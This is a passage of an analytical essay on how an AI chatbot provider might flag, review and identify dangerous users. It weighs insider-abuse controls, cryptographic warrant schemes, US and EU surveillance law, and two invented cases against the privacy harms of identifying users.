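An independent body could receive flags directly from the provider. The closest existing model is the oversight of phone records in the United Kingdom. *VAMS* (2018), a design for access logs that outsiders can verify, describes the system then in place, in which the police requested records without outside approval and an independent commissioner audited their reasons afterwards. This process was quick, but an audit can't undo a disclosure. Since 2019, an independent office has approved most requests in advance.

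*Seldom* (2024), a proposal for an anonymity network that can unmask selected users, sets two competing requirements. The authorities must get data quickly when danger is imminent, and whoever decides whether to unmask a user must be able to refuse, for example when the target is a whistleblower who threatens nobody.

Requiring several parties to act together makes it easier to block the identification of a user but harder to identify one quickly. The secret-sharing method in Apple's design can split the key to the account table among five organizations so that any three can open the account table. In the table below, each organization independently has an 80% chance of answering within the hour and a 1% chance of being corrupt. Both figures are invented.

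| Approvals needed, out of five | Enough answer within the hour | Enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 94% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 33% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring two or three approvals gives most of the protection and slows the process only a little. But the last column is worthless if one government can pressure all five approvers.

### Twitter employees who worked for Saudi Arabia

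Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. In 2022, a jury convicted him of acting as an illegal foreign agent, among other crimes. Prosecutors had told the jury that he sold user information for cash and an expensive watch, according to SecurityWeek's *Ex-Twitter Worker Gets Prison Time in Saudi ‘Spy’ Case*. The Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* says the data could be used to identify and locate users.

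The 2019 criminal complaint alleges that a second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including at least 33 for which the Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests. He left for Saudi Arabia before he could be arrested and has not stood trial.

In 2021 a Saudi court sentenced Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker who had run an anonymous satirical Twitter account, to 20 years in prison. His family believes the Twitter leak exposed him, though no court has established that. A chatbot provider holds far more information about its users than Twitter did, and even a well-paid employee can be bribed to leak it.

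### Controls on the people with access

The simplest control, giving access only to staff whose work requires it, would probably have stopped Abouammo, because a partnerships manager has no need to look up users' phone numbers. Staff who do need access require other controls.

Requiring approval by two people makes bribery harder. If one reviewer in 200 would take a bribe and a computer picks the second reviewer at random, the chance that both would take one is about one in 40,000. Most of that protection disappears if the first reviewer can choose a friend as the second. The rule helps less against honest mistakes, since both reviewers read the same alarming text and may misread it in the same way.

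*Stated grounds* are the reasons a reviewer enters before opening an account. An auditor can later compare them with what the reviewer read. A reviewer who entered "suspected nerve agent request" and then read two years of messages about a divorce would have to justify doing so.

*Logs that reviewers can't alter* preserve the evidence. One way to build them is to store with each entry a hash of that entry together with the previous hash:

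$$h_n = H(\text{entry}_n,\; h_{n-1})$$

Changing or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. If the provider gives the newest hash to an outsider each day, even its own administrators can't alter earlier entries unnoticed. But the log covers only access through the official tool, and somebody has to read it. An auditor who checks a random 5% of lookups has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of 100 improper lookups, and would almost certainly have caught at least one of Alzabarah's alleged 6,000. The chance of catching a single improper lookup is only 5%, so a reviewer who looks up one former girlfriend will usually get away with it unless she finds out.

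That is one reason for *delayed notice*. Abelson and colleagues apply a principle under which any access to a phone must be auditable and eventually disclosed to the user, even if secrecy requires a delay. A chatbot provider could tell users after 90 days that a person had read their conversations, and would need outside permission to wait longer. Notice matters most for users whom reviewers have cleared, because they know best whether the flag was absurd. But notice would frighten some of them, and US courts can forbid a provider from telling a user about a police demand.

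An appeal has to go to someone who didn't make the first decision and can restore the account. Google's refusal to restore the San Francisco father's account, even after the police cleared him, shows why.

Published counts let outsiders notice changes in how staff identify users. The useful counts are how many accounts staff looked into, how many people they identified, how many identifications skipped advance approval as emergencies, and how many identifications an auditor later found unjustified. If emergencies rose from 5% of identifications to 60%, advance approval would no longer be a check on most identifications.

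### A warrant system enforced by cryptography

All these controls depend on people following a procedure. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) examines whether mathematics could enforce one. The paper deals with encrypted messaging, where the company can't read the messages and the police want access with a warrant.

The usual proposal, *key escrow*, stores a master key somewhere safe. A thief who copies that key can read everyone's messages without leaving a trace. Green and colleagues wanted a system in which the police could not read any messages until they had publicly recorded the warrant. They divide the secrets as follows.

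| Party | What it holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient | An ordinary decryption key | Read messages addressed to them |
| The judge | A signing key | Approve warrants, but not read messages |
| The police | The secret half of a computation they have posted | Read messages that an active warrant covers |
| The public ledger | No secrets | Show everyone what the police have posted |

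The ledger is a record that anyone can read and nobody can erase. A warrant *w* goes through four steps:

1. The police describe the messages they want. The judge checks that the request satisfies a fixed public policy, such as a limit on the number of targets, and signs it.
2. The police activate the warrant by posting three things to the ledger: an encrypted list of all active warrants, some public facts about each, and a proof that the judge signed every one and that the policy allows it. The proof doesn't reveal whom the warrants name.
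3. Each sender's phone fetches the latest post and encrypts every message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. It attaches a proof that both copies contain the same message.
4. The police combine their copy with their secret half of the computation.

For a message *m* with metadata *meta* (such as the sender and time) and active warrants *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, the police get

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} m & \text{if at least one } w_i \text{ covers } \textit{meta} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

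Someone who stole the police's secret could read only messages that active warrants already covered. To add a target, the thief would have to get the judge's signature and post to the ledger. Even a corrupt judge working with corrupt police would leave a public trace. How much that trace reveals is a political choice. If the ledger shows only that the police activated one more warrant, ten improper warrants among a month's 500 will go unnoticed.

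Green and colleagues prove that this *prospective* system, which opens only messages sent after a warrant becomes active, meets their definition if standard cryptographic tools are secure. The general form is feasible but very inefficient. A more efficient version works if each warrant names specific users.

Opening *past* messages is a different problem because the police may get a warrant a year after the sender encrypts a message, when the sender's phone can no longer take part. One option is to create a master key from the start, but a thief could then steal it and use it undetected. The other is to encrypt the message so that only a future event can unlock it, which cryptographers call *extractable witness encryption*. Anyone who supplies a certain proof can then open the message. Here, the proof would be a signed warrant together with evidence that the police posted the notice.

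The paper proves that a *retrospective* system is possible if such encryption exists for this kind of proof, and that building any retrospective system that meets the definition would also mean building a form of that encryption. Researchers consider the general-purpose version implausible. Green and colleagues don't claim that every special case is impossible. A simple ledger under one operator might work, but anyone who corrupted the operator could get around the record. The paper concludes that a meaningfully secure retrospective system is impractical with known techniques.

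That is a problem for finding dangerous chatbot users, because most of the evidence is in past conversations. If a classifier flags the twelfth of a dangerous user's 20 conversations, a prospective system could open only the last eight. A provider that keeps readable text can open all 20, but then only its procedures and hardware protect other users' conversations. It could still use the ledger and post an entry before each identification, which would expose careless or excessive use but wouldn't stop an operator who bypassed the tool.

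*Keys Under Doormats*, an earlier critique by security experts, objects to any kind of built-in police access because the added complexity creates weaknesses that nobody anticipates. In 2004 and 2005, for example, unknown intruders used the wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to calls on about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Kaptchuk, in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, partly agrees, calling a backdoor without protections against abuse "a recipe for disaster". Green and colleagues say they are not proposing that anyone deploy their system.

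### Warrants for conversations

American police normally need a warrant to get the text of private messages from a company. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Stored Communications Act also requires a warrant for prompts and responses, since courts have long treated text typed into websites as communications even though a computer receives it. OpenAI's policy is to demand a warrant or its equivalent for content. In December, however, Judge Corley ruled that OpenAI hadn't shown that the act covers ChatGPT, which weakens Pfefferkorn's argument. The act also protects identity less than content, because the police can get a subscriber's name and payment details with a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval.

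The Constitution may protect users even if the act doesn't. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people lose their expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily give a company, such as bank records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to the location records that Google kept for its users, and held that the police conduct a search when they obtain them. The Court compared those records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own. Conversations with a chatbot seem at least as personal.

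No federal court had ruled on chatbot histories by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). But Fallon, a lawyer writing about *Chatrie*, notes that Pennsylvania's supreme court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records.

*Chatrie* is also an example of identification in stages. The police were looking for a bank robber and had no suspect. Google first gave them nameless records for 19 phones near the bank, then fuller but still nameless records for nine, and finally three names. A safety team could do the same with conversations. In *Chatrie*, though, the police chose which phones went on to each next stage, and the justices did not decide whether the warrant for this procedure was valid.

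Investigators use a *reverse warrant* when they have a clue and want to find out who fits it, and OpenAI has received at least one. In 2025, child exploitation investigators knew a suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover agent that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had written that prompt. The prompt was harmless, and so unusual that probably only one person had written it, but a warrant for everyone who asked about a certain poison could identify thousands of people.

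### When a company's search becomes the government's

When a US provider chooses to scan its users' content, the scan is a private search and the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply. If the government compels the scanning, or encourages it enough, the provider becomes an agent of the state and the scan becomes a government search. Such a search is normally done without a warrant, so courts may exclude the evidence it finds. A law that forced companies to look for dangerous users could therefore make those users harder to convict.

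The reporting duty for child abuse images avoids this problem because it doesn't require a search. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, quotes an appeals court as saying that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes the same model for credible threats of serious harm, so companies wouldn't have to search for them.

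Closing that loophole revives the constitutional problem. The proposed Cooper Davis Act would require companies to report drug crimes and forbid them from deliberately avoiding knowledge of those crimes. *Digital Dog Sniffers*, a law review note, argues that this would push providers into large-scale automated searches for a kind of crime that depends heavily on context. *Internet.gov* makes a similar argument about the EARN IT Act, under which companies would have had to scan for abuse images to avoid lawsuits.

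Even when a private company lawfully scans a user's files, the police may need a warrant to open the ones it flags. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), Google's software had reported about 220 files that no employee had viewed, and a detective opened three or four of them without a warrant. Two federal appeals courts allow this when a file exactly matches one that a company employee has already seen, and three don't. The software in this case also accepted inexact matches, and the judges knew of no court that had allowed police to open files without a warrant based on such matches. They upheld the conviction on other grounds.

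A classifier's flag on a new conversation is even further from an exact match. So if the provider's staff haven't read the conversation, the police probably need a warrant or a real emergency to read it. Sealed checks would then protect users from warrantless police searches as well as from the provider's staff. An independent body might face the same requirement as the police. According to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken by ECSPs*, the Second Circuit treats NCMEC, the nonprofit clearing house for abuse reports, as a governmental entity. Courts could treat a new clearing house for AI threats the same way.

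### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

European law restrains companies directly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a provider that reads conversations for safety will usually rely on its *legitimate interests*. The provider must show that the interest is real, that reading the conversations is necessary to serve it, and that the user's rights don't outweigh it. For data about health, religion or sexuality, a legitimate interest alone isn't enough.

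*Necessary* means that no less intrusive method would do the job about as well. If a reviewer can clear most conversations seeing only a case number, it is hard to argue that they need the user's name from the start. *Proportionate* means that the benefit justifies the intrusion. Reading one flagged conversation about nerve agents could be proportionate, but keeping a named file on everyone who ever mentioned poison probably wouldn't be.

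The EU's Court of Justice is stricter when a law imposes the search. In a 2022 ruling on the automated screening of air passengers, it noted that at least five of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been flagged wrongly. It required a person to check each match and ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria. In the earlier illustration, 11 of every 12 conversations still flagged after two checks were harmless, so the court would be at least as suspicious of a compulsory system for chatbots.

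In 2021 the same court held that the police need approval from a court or an independent body before they obtain revealing communications data, and that a prosecutor running the investigation doesn't count as independent. In an emergency, the review can follow shortly afterwards.

### Arguments for broad and narrow access

Severe danger is a reason to examine more flags carefully, but a weak reason to identify users early. People who want broad access argue from the size of the harm. Suppose an engineered epidemic is 10 million times as bad as wrongly identifying someone, and identifying the user would prevent it one time in ten. By the formula for referrals, identification is then worthwhile at odds of one to a million. The first check in the earlier illustration already brought the odds to about 1 to 10,500, so this reasoning would justify identifying all million innocent people that check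 flagged. But it compares identification only with doing nothing, when a second check would remove most of those people with little downside.

Another argument is that death is irreversible, while a provider can apologize to an innocent user and pay compensation. Those remedies often work in a country with honest police, but they can't undo the harm to a dissident whose name reaches a hostile government. A provider can also take reversible steps first, by saving the text and pausing the account while someone decides whether to identify the user.

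The argument that there is *no other witness* is harder to answer, because a chatbot conversation may have no reader unless the provider supplies one. Many attackers tell somebody, as the Secret Service found with school attacks, but a careful poisoner may not. Defenders of privacy can reply that a diary has no other witness either, and nobody proposes to inspect diaries. The comparison fails when the chatbot helps the poisoner, for example by correcting the dose, which a diary can't do.

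On the other side, EFF, an American digital-rights group, warns that without privacy protections people would hesitate to use AI for learning, expression and seeking help. Indirect evidence comes from Jonathon Penney, who found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Those readers feared a government, and a company's narrow, well-explained safety review could have a much smaller effect. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect for chatbots.

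There is better evidence that data collected for one purpose gets used for others. Google received its first warrant to identify phones near a crime scene in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. According to Pfefferkorn, these warrants eventually made up more than a quarter of all those Google received in the US. Google later moved the location data onto users' devices, where the company could no longer search it. De Mello Barreto suggests that a law on AI monitoring could limit scanning to predefined catastrophic risks, forbid the police to use the data for anything else, and let wronged users sue. Such limits would help, but a later parliament can repeal them, and the data will still exist.

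Errors also affect some groups more than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that common classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. A threat classifier could misjudge dialects, slang or rap lyrics in the same way. A reviewer who doesn't know the idiom may confirm the mistake, but varied and well-trained reviewers can correct it. A provider can test for this bias without recording anyone's race by having staff write the same harmless messages in different dialects and comparing how often each version is flagged.

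### Two flags

In the first of two invented cases, someone with a personal account spends three weeks asking how to grow a dangerous bacterium, how to dry it into particles small enough to inhale, and how to buy the equipment without registering a laboratory. The user names no target or date. In the second, a user writes at ten on a Friday night that everyone at the office will be sorry on Monday. Earlier that week, the same user had asked for help with a resignation letter and for the opening hours of a shooting range.

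| Who decides | The bacterium | The office |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Identify the user the same day, but may only ban the account because nothing is imminent | Can identify the user within the hour, and the result depends on who is on shift |
| Business customer | Has no role with a personal account; a university could check at once whether the work is approved | Would know who is in danger, but might dismiss someone who only meant to resign |
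| Court | Would probably grant a warrant, if someone told the police | Could rule by telephone, but might find the evidence too thin |
| Independent body | Has time to ask a microbiologist | Helps only if somebody is on call |
| Three of five parties | Would probably agree within days | Might still lack the third approval on Monday |

The stakes in the bacterium case are enormous, but there is little urgency. The provider can save the text and suspend the account immediately, then wait a day or two for outside approval before anyone learns the user's name. The delay would do little harm, and in that time a specialist might notice that the questions come from a textbook, though the one about avoiding registration would be hard to explain innocently. Because no date is known, the case may not qualify for the emergency exception that lets American companies volunteer message contents to the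 police. An outside body that could apply for a warrant would solve this problem.

In the office case, advance approval by a committee could come too late. Two members of the safety staff should be able to identify the user that night if they record their reasons in writing. An outsider should then review the decision within days, much as European judges allow for urgent police requests. Before the staff identify the user, the model can ask what will happen on Monday. The user may answer that they are quitting and taking with them the only person who understands the payroll system. If the answer is about the shooting range, the staff have a much better reason to identify the user.
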